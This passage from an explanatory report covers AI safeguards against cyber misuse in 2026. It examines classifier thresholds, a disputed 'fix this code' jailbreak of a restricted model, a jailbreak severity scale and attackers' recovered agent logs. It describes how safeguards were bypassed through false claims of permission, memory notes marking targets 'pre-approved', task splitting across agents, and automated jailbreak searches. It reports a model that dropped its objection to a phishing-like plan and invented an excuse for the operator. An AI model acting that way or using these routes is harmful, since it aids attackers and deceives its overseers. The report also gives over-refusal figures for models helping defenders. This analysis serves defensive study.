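The saving in computation is large and clear, but the gains in refusal rate and resistance to jailbreaks are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own rebuilt copy of the first design had a rate of only 0.073%, so the new techniques explain little of that drop. The testers found one jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, which is too few to estimate a rate reliably. At the first design's rate, they would have expected three or four, and would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time. Experts working outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the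 version with two classifiers, though they needed automated tools and much effort.

### From weapons to hacking

Neither paper tested requests about breaking into computers, which are harder for a classifier to screen because so many of the people asking are defenders.

Fable 5's cyber classifiers sort requests into the four categories described earlier. Anthropic treats them as follows:

| Category | Two examples | Intended treatment |
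|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Tampering with logs; hijacking internet traffic routes | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Guessing passwords in bulk; breaking out of a virtual machine | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Listing a company's public services; testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Translating code into a safer language; planning for disasters | Allow, apart from mistakes |

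The third category is treated oddly because of the safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. The margin also limits what a weak jailbreak can achieve. An attacker who fools the classifier slightly may only get through a request that falls inside the margin, such as one to find a flaw that other models can also find.

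Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Blocked requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, so a false alarm gave the user a lower-quality answer instead of none. Some of the blocked requests were obviously harmless. In June 2026 a writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the filter switched him to the weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

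Tech Jacks Solutions reported that, in Anthropic's early data, such switches occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure isn't comparable to the 0.05% above, because a session may contain many requests. It is also an average over all users, most of whom do no security work. After a reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict Fable 5 that June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

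A developer can narrow a classifier's safety margin after release. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company relaxed this in August. Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier. Biology questions then triggered about 85% fewer switches to a weaker model. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful content but doesn't report how often it misses it, so the announcement doesn't show how much of the drop came from more accurate classification rather than a looser threshold.

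### Why most blocked requests are harmless

When attacks are rare, most of the requests that even a good classifier blocks are harmless. Suppose a developer receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious, and can choose between two classifier settings.

| | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests detected | 95% | 80% |
| Harmless requests blocked | 1% | 0.1% |
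| Malicious requests caught | 95 | 80 |
| Malicious requests missed | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless requests blocked (number) | 9,999 | About 1,000 |
| Share of blocks that are right | 0.9% | 7.4% |

Fewer than one in a hundred of the strict setting's blocks are correct. It blocks 95 of the 100 malicious requests, but also 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 10,000. Screening for a rare disease has the same problem, because most of the people tested are healthy.

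The strict setting catches 15 more malicious requests than the lenient one but blocks about 9,000 more harmless ones, or about 600 for each extra catch. That could be justified if the 15 requests concern nerve agents, but not if they concern phishing emails that the attacker could write without help. Real developers also have to choose a setting without knowing how many malicious requests the classifier misses, because nobody can count them.

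A single block is also too little evidence for a ban. If each request came from a different person and the developer banned everyone the strict setting blocked, it would ban about 105 innocent customers for every attacker. Stronger evidence could come from repeated flags or from a person reading the conversation.

### Two hundred tries

An attacker doesn't have to succeed the first time. If each malicious request has a 1% chance of slipping through, and the tries are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of *n* tries gets through is

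1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a classifier stops 99% of attacks and each try is independent, the chance that at least one gets through passes 50% at 69 tries and reaches about 87% at 200. The classifier therefore gives little protection against someone who can keep trying for an afternoon.

Real tries aren't independent, though. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested several models with 100 undisguised harmful requests and counted a request as a success if any of the repeated tries worked. Against GPT-4o, seven of the 100 succeeded within five tries. If every try had the same independent chance of working, about 69 would have succeeded within 80 tries, but only 11 did. Probably a few requests were borderline and the rest would have failed however often anyone repeated them. Against Vicuna, an older and weaker open model, successes rose from 58 within five tries to 98 within 80.

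Account bans are designed to stop attempts from being independent. If a developer closes an account after 20 blocked attempts, the attacker's chance of success per account drops to about 18%. Someone who can open ten accounts gets 200 attempts again, and the overall chance returns to 87%. This helps explain why the groups that Google described in May 2026 registered accounts automatically. To stop them, the developer has to detect that the same attacker controls all ten accounts.

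Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute built a fully automated attack that found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers, but the search set off many flags. They concluded that developers need to monitor batches of requests as well as judge each one individually.

Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. People learn from each refusal, so the two-hundredth try may be much better than the first. Once someone has a universal jailbreak, the next request's chance of success rises from 1% to near certainty. The 87% figure illustrates how small error rates add up over many attempts, but the real figure for a given attacker could be well above or below it.

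Developers can also change the classifier between tries. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used real conversations collected over ten months to test how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date. Retraining it every week on its own labels cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, while it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests.

### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures safeguards by how long its own experts take to defeat them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert took ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for questions about biological misuse on the earlier model, but needed more than seven hours and a new jailbreak on the later one.

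That progress is real but limited to the best-defended topic on the best-defended models. Xander Davies, a researcher at the Institute, gave a figure of about five hours for biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content (Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*). The Institute notes that some companies run extra classifiers for only one kind of misuse, and that topics with fewer harmless uses may be easier to defend. Cybersecurity has many harmless uses, so it may be harder to defend.

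More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In a public attack competition, models' general ability explained less than a tenth of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. The Institute attributes most of the difference to how much work each company puts into its safeguards. It found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

Seven hours is little time for a state-backed hacking group, though the Institute expects that a novice would need far longer. The Institute's times measure how long it takes to make a model comply, not whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could have used them.

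### Stacking defences and reading the model's internal activity

If one safeguard misses some attacks, a developer can add another. Luo and Han tested 15 defences against attacks drawn from a set of 19. Some of the defences screen the request, some rewrite it and some screen the answer. No single defence was best in every case, but well-chosen combinations stopped many more attacks with little loss in the quality of ordinary answers.

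The researchers picked the defences partly by testing them on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, weak models on which differences between defences are easier to see, and then tried them on newer small models from OpenAI and Google. Every attack was a single prompt made by a known method. An attacker who adapted to a particular combination of defences would be a harder test, and *The Attacker Moves Second* showed that individual defences did badly against attackers who adapted to them.

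Stacking guards can add false alarms. If any guard can block a request on its own, the stack blocks every harmless request that at least one guard flags, so three guards that each wrongly block 0.1% of harmless requests could together block up to 0.3%. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by averaging the scores of their probe and classifier. They found that the mistakes of these two were more independent of each other than those of two ordinary classifiers, which is why the average worked better than either score alone.

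Their probe is part of wider work on detecting jailbreaks from a model's internal activity. Rewording a request to disguise it may still leave a recognisable pattern in that activity. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, found such patterns in several small open models. They then used a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety training removed, and skipped the layers where the pattern was strongest. This blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts.

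The remaining 6% would be far too many for a commercial service. In the example of a million requests, it would affect about 60,000 harmless ones, while Anthropic's final system would refuse about 500. The result is better evidence that the signal exists than that this method of using it is ready for commercial use.

### Letting verified defenders through

No threshold can separate two identically worded requests, so OpenAI and Anthropic loosen restrictions for customers whose identity and work they have checked. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) shows the difference with two requests made at different levels of access.

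In the first request, a user asks for working code that demonstrates a published flaw. An ordinary user of GPT-5.5 gets a refusal and an offer of safer help, such as a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. A verified defender gets the code. In the second request, the user asks the model to try that code on a live website. The verified defender also gets a refusal this time, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version that OpenAI offers to a small group under stricter checks, complies. The user does not state who owns the website in the second request. OpenAI grants permission based on what it knows about the customer and the uses it has approved.

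OpenAI says it trained the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests, and that the model is not meant to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5. On 1 June 2026, OpenAI began requiring individual members with the most permissive access to use phishing-resistant login methods, to make their accounts harder to steal. Organisations can instead attest that their own login system is phishing-resistant. At the verified level, safeguards are still supposed to block password theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems.

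Anthropic calls its three tiers Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access, and puts each applicant in the highest one it qualifies for. Members get classifiers that block less. Defense Access customers have until 15 December 2026 to adopt phishing-resistant logins and stop using API keys, which until then expire every seven days. This would have limited the damage from a forgotten key like LiteLLM's.

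Verification leaves out some legitimate defenders. Anthropic takes a more cautious approach to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A security firm can apply to use the models on a client's systems if its own staff operate them, but as of October 2026 it couldn't yet get approval for a product that clients use themselves. The classifiers may interrupt those without access even on work that Anthropic considers benign. In July, Anthropic listed taking malware apart among the benign uses that Fable 5's classifiers weren't meant to block, yet its October guidance warns ordinary users that malware analysis may be interrupted.

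Approval can also come too late. Anthropic aims to answer applications within seven business days, which suits a security team that plans ahead. If Larkfield's only IT manager discovered an intruder on a Friday night and had never applied, he would have to work with the ordinary safeguards. Models may then refuse to help, as defenders dealing with an intrusion at Hugging Face found in 2026.

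## April to August 2026: A disputed jailbreak takes two models offline

In early April 2026 Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not offer to the public. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing exploits for them. According to SC Media, about 200 organisations had access before June through Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive work. *Behold Mythos!* describes the model's successor, Mythos 5, as able to break into software that people had believed secure.

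This skill made jailbreaks more serious. Buyers of WormGPT in 2023 got little they couldn't find elsewhere, but someone who jailbroke Mythos might use it to find zero-day flaws.

On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share one underlying model. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners, and released Fable 5 to everyone with much stricter classifiers. In the month before the release, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards, because little else prevented the public from using Mythos's abilities.

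Both models were offline three days later.

### From Amazon's call to the suspension

Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. In one case it also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June and shared its findings. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

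Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at the company, the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and provided no further details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a Commerce Department export-control order barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models but kept its older ones available.

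On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

### What the researchers asked for

The fullest public account of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, who created Microsoft's first programme for paying people to report flaws. Anthropic gave her the report, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it.

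According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. When they then asked the models to fix the code, Fable 5 complied. They took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the repairs.

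Programmers often have to test a repair by attempting the attack it should prevent. The same script can therefore look like routine work to a defender and like an exploit to an official. This may explain why accounts of the jailbreak differ so much. Moussouris describes scripts that test patches, while David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

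### The disagreement over what counts as a jailbreak

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the government's case as Sacks described it. A "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak, the administration had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. Sacks presented the order as a last resort. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated and was "overly confident". Officials did not consider competing models a similar threat because they thought none had reached Mythos's level.

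Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the day of the order, that the technique had exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It objected that a narrow finding did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and argued that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

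Anthropic later published comparisons to support this. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws described in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration.

Moussouris went further and said there had been no bypass. Defenders need a model that can find a flaw, repair it and check the repair, and in her view Fable 5 had done what it should. She argued that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence.

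By the usual definition this was a jailbreak, because Fable 5 refused one request and accepted another that led to much the same result. Anthropic accepts that the technique bypassed a safeguard, but says it reached only requests in the safety margin, which the company blocks as a precaution although they are probably harmless. Moussouris may be right that Fable 5 should have reviewed the code when first asked, but her argument is better understood as a criticism of the safeguard, because the researchers still got around a refusal.

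Anthropic's description of the behaviour as routine defensive work is also slightly too favourable. The rules it published in July list exploit development as a high-risk activity that Fable 5's classifiers should block. If the demonstration counts as an exploit, the technique went beyond the safety margin, even though the result gave an attacker nothing new. In its first statement, Anthropic mentioned only the discovery of flaws.

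The comparisons show that weaker models could do what Fable 5 did in Amazon's tests, but officials were worried about what else the technique might unlock. Known and planted flaws let researchers check the answers, but they are poor evidence about whether the same wording would make Fable 5 find a flaw that only Mythos could find. Someone would have to test the technique on code containing such flaws. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it doesn't describe a test of this kind.

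The government has published no evidence that the technique could do more, so Anthropic has the better case on the public record. Officials still had reasons not to rely on Anthropic's assurances alone. The company said that thousands of hours of testing before release had produced no universal jailbreak, one that unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. But *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's own safety report on Fable 5 as showing that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer work by agents within days.

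### Interests and missing documents

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so Amazon stood to lose money from the suspension. That makes its concern more credible, although nobody outside the company knows what it expected the government to do. An Amazon spokesperson told Axios that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it doesn't disclose those discussions.

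The administration was already in conflict with Anthropic, having tried earlier in the year to label the company a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. Senator Mark Warner questioned whether "objective national security concerns" motivated the order, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic had a new product to sell and a reputation for careful safeguards to protect.

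Moussouris said Anthropic was not paying her, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026). But Anthropic had chosen her as a reader, and her company sells help with managing vulnerabilities. She also sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, the department she was criticising. Dozens of security specialists, including Moussouris, signed an open letter asking the department to lift the controls. She said the other signatories had not read Amazon's report, so the letter is better evidence of how much defenders valued the models than of how serious the finding was.

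Amazon's report, the government's analysis, and whatever the other companies had told officials remained unpublished. Outsiders therefore have to rely on Moussouris's account of the method, Anthropic's comparisons, and what Sacks and unnamed officials have said about the danger.

### Can a government export-control a chatbot?

The Commerce Department did not publish its legal basis either. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks it most likely used the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations let the department impose a licence requirement immediately by writing to a company, as it had done to block sales of advanced chips to China. They also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Nobody had previously used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

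Export controls apply most easily to a model's files, since anyone who has the files can run the model. But Fable 5's customers never receive its files. They send requests to Anthropic's servers, and export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law was enough.

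The department could argue instead that some of the model's answers, such as information needed to build tools for cyberattacks, are controlled technology. A ban on all foreign use would then be easier to justify if Anthropic's safeguards couldn't reliably block those answers. The legal question therefore depends partly on the technical dispute over how well the safeguards work.

One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the order created a "de-facto licensing regime", because companies would avoid releasing a powerful model without the White House's consent. Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but it objected that this order lacked a transparent process and clear standards, which it wanted Congress to establish. When the controls ended, the company promised to give the government expanded early access to its most capable models and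 their safeguards, and to notify it promptly of significant jailbreaks.

### A repair with a doubtful benefit

Anthropic developed the new classifier while working with the government. It stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but causes more false alarms. Anthropic did not say how many more. The company says Fable 5 may still give information in a very small fraction of cases, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

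The blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own tests, it was one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8 refuses such requests, an attacker can still get what Amazon's researchers got. The new classifier is useful mainly as a precaution against someone using the same wording to access abilities that only Fable 5 has.

In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argued that this was the harm she had predicted, because defenders spend their days on routine coding and debugging. She said most of them would never qualify for Mythos, while attackers could keep using foreign and open-weight models. She also expected other American developers to adopt similarly strict safeguards to avoid being placed under an order themselves. Neither she nor Anthropic measured how much work the new classifier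 disrupted, so its harm to defenders is as hard to estimate as its benefit.

Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new versions of the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is accurate, the department's own specialists thought highly of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* also says that CAISI independently verified the figure of over 99%, but Anthropic's announcement does not claim this.

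### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Companies and governments share a measure of severity for ordinary software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), on which EchoLeak scored 9.3 out of 10. Jailbreaks had no equivalent. In early July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes.

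| Axis | What reviewers assess | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools or models can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack the technique works for | It works on a single vulnerability | It works across many tasks |
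| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, kept confidential | It is already public |

Of these axes, capability gain concerns skill in hacking and ease of weaponisation concerns skill in prompting. Reviewers should lower the capability gain score if an attacker needs hacking skill to tell the model's good answers from its bad ones. A jailbreak could be hard to reproduce and still help an expert hacker a great deal, or be easy to reproduce and help them little.

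Reviewers assess capability gain first. If it is zero, they stop and assign the lowest level, CJS-0, which Anthropic calls "Informational". Otherwise they add the four scores and convert the total into a level, up to CJS-4 for critical cases. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. Reviewers can raise the resulting level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already exposed a severe flaw in widely used software, if no fix is possible soon, or if an attacker could combine the jailbreak with others.

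*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes some of Anthropic's worked examples. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack rates CJS-4. A jailbreak that produces an SQL injection example found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

Another example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component that a vast number of Java programs contained. If a jailbroken model had found it in December 2021, before any other tool could, the attacker would have gained a great deal and the jailbreak would get a higher level. The same behaviour today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell and the attacker gains nothing.

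This makes sense when a developer is deciding how urgently to respond. But a technique that finds only Log4Shell in a test might also find the next flaw like it before anyone else does. If reviewers score only what the tester found, they could give a dangerous technique a CJS-0.

### Rating the Amazon finding

The following rating is an interpretation of the draft scale, not an official score from Anthropic or the government.

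Based on Anthropic's evidence, several other models could find the flaws and produce the demonstration, so the capability gain is zero and the scoring stops at CJS-0.

If officials were instead right that the technique gave attackers some new ability, the other three axes would count. Breadth would be above zero, since the technique worked on more than one flaw. Ease of weaponisation is harder to judge, because the request was simple but the researchers had to do further work by hand. Discoverability would now get the full score, since the wording appeared in the headline of a Fortune article, *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026), three days after the order. Publicity about the dispute would have made the jailbreak more severe.

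The rating depends almost entirely on the first axis, which is what the two sides disagreed about. On 12 June, the scale would have directed attention to whether the technique let Fable 5 do anything that cheaper models couldn't. People could have tested that, though the scale would not have settled the argument.

A reviewer persuaded by Moussouris might also hesitate over the result because she says nobody can meaningfully fix the behaviour, and under the draft, the lack of a near-term fix is one reason to raise a level. Raising the level of a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing would be odd, but Anthropic should state whether the zero rule takes priority.

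### Who measures the baseline, and who decides

Someone has to decide which tools count as already available and then run them. In the Amazon case, Anthropic did both, after the order and with its own business at stake. Its results may well be right, but outsiders can't repeat the tests without Amazon's code and prompts.

The baseline also changes with every new model. If a competitor releases a powerful hacking model with weak safeguards, the capability gain from jailbreaking other companies' models falls, and so do the ratings. The lower ratings accurately describe what an attacker gains, but they also mean that one careless company can make jailbreaks of all the other companies' models look less serious while the overall danger rises.

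Four days before Anthropic announced its framework, CNAS proposed that CAISI and the National Security Agency receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them and test them on models from across the industry. Its scale, like Anthropic's, has four axes. Three measure much the same things as Anthropic's: how many kinds of request a jailbreak works for, how dangerous the result is, and how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. The fourth, depth, records whether the jailbreak works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or an agent's extended work. Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for depth, although the 2025 espionage campaign was alarming largely because Claude could carry an attack from one stage to the next.

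CNAS proposes matching the government's response to the severity of the jailbreak. A minor jailbreak might need only a patch, while a worse one could justify limiting the model to verified users or cutting off public access. In June the government had no such process, and it used one of the most drastic measures within a day of Amazon's call. But giving the job to a government body would not remove every conflict of interest, because the administration is hostile towards Anthropic.

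In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) call for an independent clearinghouse. They support Anthropic's scale but object to developers grading jailbreaks of their own models, because a developer that boasts about withstanding outside tests has a reason to understate the severity of a successful attack. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers. He says developers listen to its findings but dispute how severe the problems are and decide alone when to fix them.

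Resilient Cyber suggests handing the scale to an existing standards group such as CoSAI or OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software flaws. OWASP already has a draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities in general. Resilient Cyber's writer is one of its founding members, which may explain the preference, but one scale with a neutral owner would still be better than a different scale for every developer.

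The same article warns that Anthropic's scale has a gap similar to one in CVSS. For years, US government agencies used CVSS scores to decide what to repair first, even though a score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether outsiders can reach the affected machine. The government has since replaced that approach with one that considers such circumstances. Circumstances also matter for jailbreaks, since the same one could be a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot and a serious danger in an agent that controls a company's production systems.

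### Where an outsider can report a jailbreak

A scale is of little use if people who find jailbreaks have nowhere to report them. Most AI vendors that took a position on jailbreaks in 2025 refused to accept reports of them, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave found the situation little better in August 2026. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper had emailed SpaceXAI, which was then named xAI, about a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and had received only an automated reply.

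OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must first be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Secrecy is reasonable while a dangerous jailbreak still works. After that, it mainly protects the developer's reputation, and it can prevent a researcher from warning another company whose model has the same weakness.

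When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a different programme for reporting jailbreaks that enable hacking. Anyone can report one without signing such an agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish the finding after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the more open rules to the pressure of the suspension, since Anthropic kept the stricter rules for jailbreaks related to weapons.

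They want developers to use the system that has existed for software since 1988, when a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University began taking reports and passing them to every affected vendor. Researchers keep a flaw secret for a limited time so that vendors can fix it, and then publish. In July 2026 a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the same centre, but it still depends on developers choosing to respond.

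Public claims of jailbreaks are hard to assess without such a process. The researcher known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 shortly after its June release, but an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safeguards.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) offers independent evidence, though it did not test Pliny's technique. In July, FAR.AI's researchers estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. They found none below about $14,000 for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to jailbreak, and Grok cost $24 in its weakest area. Finding no jailbreak in such a test doesn't mean that none exists. Five days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal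 jailbreak that had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

Anthropic had invited criticism of its severity scale and expected to revise it. As of early December 2026, it appears that Anthropic has not announced a revised version and that no other developer has announced formally adopting the scale.

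## July to December 2026: Attackers' own logs and the rise in automated attacks

In August 2026 Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network equipment company Cisco, published evidence of how attackers had used AI. Its researchers had recovered the attackers' own records, including the prompts they typed. Earlier evidence had come mostly from AI providers.

Programming agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex keep logs on the user's computer. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* reports that Talos found such logs because attackers had accidentally exposed them online. Some of the same machines also held the attackers' tools, target lists and stolen data, so Talos could compare what the attackers had asked for with what resulted, which a provider can rarely do.

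Talos sorted its material into three kinds of use. Some people used a model to write malicious software. Some used it to expand a criminal business, for example by building a chatbot to cheat cryptocurrency owners. Others used it to look for vulnerabilities, often saying they were after bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of flaws. Talos couldn't always tell whether they were honest, but it took one person to be a genuine researcher because they had written down the exact limits of a real bounty programme and produced more than 40 findings with supporting evidence.

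### Permission that nobody checked

Talos found no sophisticated jailbreaks in the logs. Most of the time, the attackers told the model they were allowed to do the work, and it complied. They said they owned the equipment, were playing capture-the-flag or were hunting for bug bounties. One fraudster, probably a Russian speaker, saved a note in the model's long-term memory saying all targets were "pre-approved", so the claim applied to every later session. Others split a risky job across several sessions, much as the spies in Anthropic's 2025 case had done.

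In one case the model accepted a claim it had good reason to doubt. An operator wanted to send an "account update" to millions of old addresses to find out which still worked. The model objected that the recipients had never joined the service and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". When the operator said the addresses belonged to his own former users, the model dropped its objection, even though the data files carried the names of other companies. It made up an innocent explanation for those names, one that the operator hadn't offered.

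Models sometimes did not comply immediately, or at all. One refused to run exploit code against a live website without written authorisation, and models frequently asked for proof before continuing in the more doubtful bounty cases. But the person whose exploit request was refused got help with password attacks in other conversations, after giving short assurances such as "my own server".

The same kind of claim can make models more likely to refuse honest defenders. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 requests that students made while defending live systems in a US competition, and reported the results in *Defensive Refusal Bias*. They tested three models from 2024 and counted vague or evasive answers as refusals. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned permission or the competition, and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed the mention from the same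 requests, refusals fell to 13.7%, so the claim itself seems to account for most of the difference. The refusal rate reached 50% when a request also contained a word such as "exploit", but the published rates imply only about ten such requests.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Talos studied newer models and attackers who could argue with a model over many messages, while Campbell and colleagues looked at single exchanges. Talos would also have found little evidence of attackers who gave up after a refusal.

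### What skill added

One of the novices asked for a tool to flood a network with traffic, supposedly to test the protection on a home network. The model asked about the target and then wrote the tool. When the tool malfunctioned, the novice could only describe the symptoms and ask for another repair. The requests gradually revealed a plan involving nearly 2,000 Android televisions that the novice seemed to control already. The model then refused to help further, even when the novice insisted that the televisions were virtual machines. The novice already had the basic tool by then, but someone who needs a model for every repair has to get past its safeguards every time.

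A framework called Hephaestus could carry out a break-in from the first research to lasting access without supervision. Its makers gave more than a dozen agents separate roles and wrote 15 playbooks, each for one stage of an attack. No agent had the whole plan, and the instructions avoided words that sounded like hacking. Cisco Talos found that the operators had broken into a series of organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia, and saw little or no sign of refusals. Designing such a system takes a good understanding of how the stages of a break-in fit together, which the novice with the televisions lacked.

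Most of the other cases fell somewhere between these two.

| Operator, as Talos assessed them | What AI did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced with bulk mail, weaker at programming | Built and maintained the mailing platform | The platform sent mail, but a standard authentication check failed throughout the recorded period |
| Competent at running attacks, weaker at programming | Helped turn public research on a known flaw into a tool for stealing passwords and keys | Data from 54 targets; the target list held 9,180 |
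| Junior-to-intermediate security tester, weaker at programming | Issued more than 500 commands against various websites | About 1.9 million password guesses in one attack, none of them correct |

Talos concludes that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what AI adds. Guru and colleagues had found only a weak link between skill and their risk score for accounts that Anthropic had banned, but that score measures how worrying a case is, while Talos looked at how well people's projects worked. However, Talos judged people's skill largely from the same logs and tools it used to judge their results, so anyone who built something impressive was likely to look skilled.

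### What careless attackers can't show

Everyone in the sample had left their records where a stranger could find them. The sample therefore excludes more careful attackers, as well as people who used a model that kept no log. If careful attackers are also more skilled, the study underestimates what the best attackers can do.

The study also can't give a success rate for claims of permission, because Talos describes cases without counting how many requests each model received or refused. Its finding that such claims usually sufficed is therefore an impression from the logs, though a well-informed one. Projects that ended when a model refused the first prompt would leave few traces, which makes the safeguards look weaker than they are.

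Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos told Axios that companies should not trust model guardrails and should build their own protections. Cisco sells such protections, but the logs support his advice. Some attackers in the logs also appeared to be using AI accounts and access tokens that belonged to other companies, which is a problem for providers that rely on banning accounts.

### Models under test break into Hugging Face

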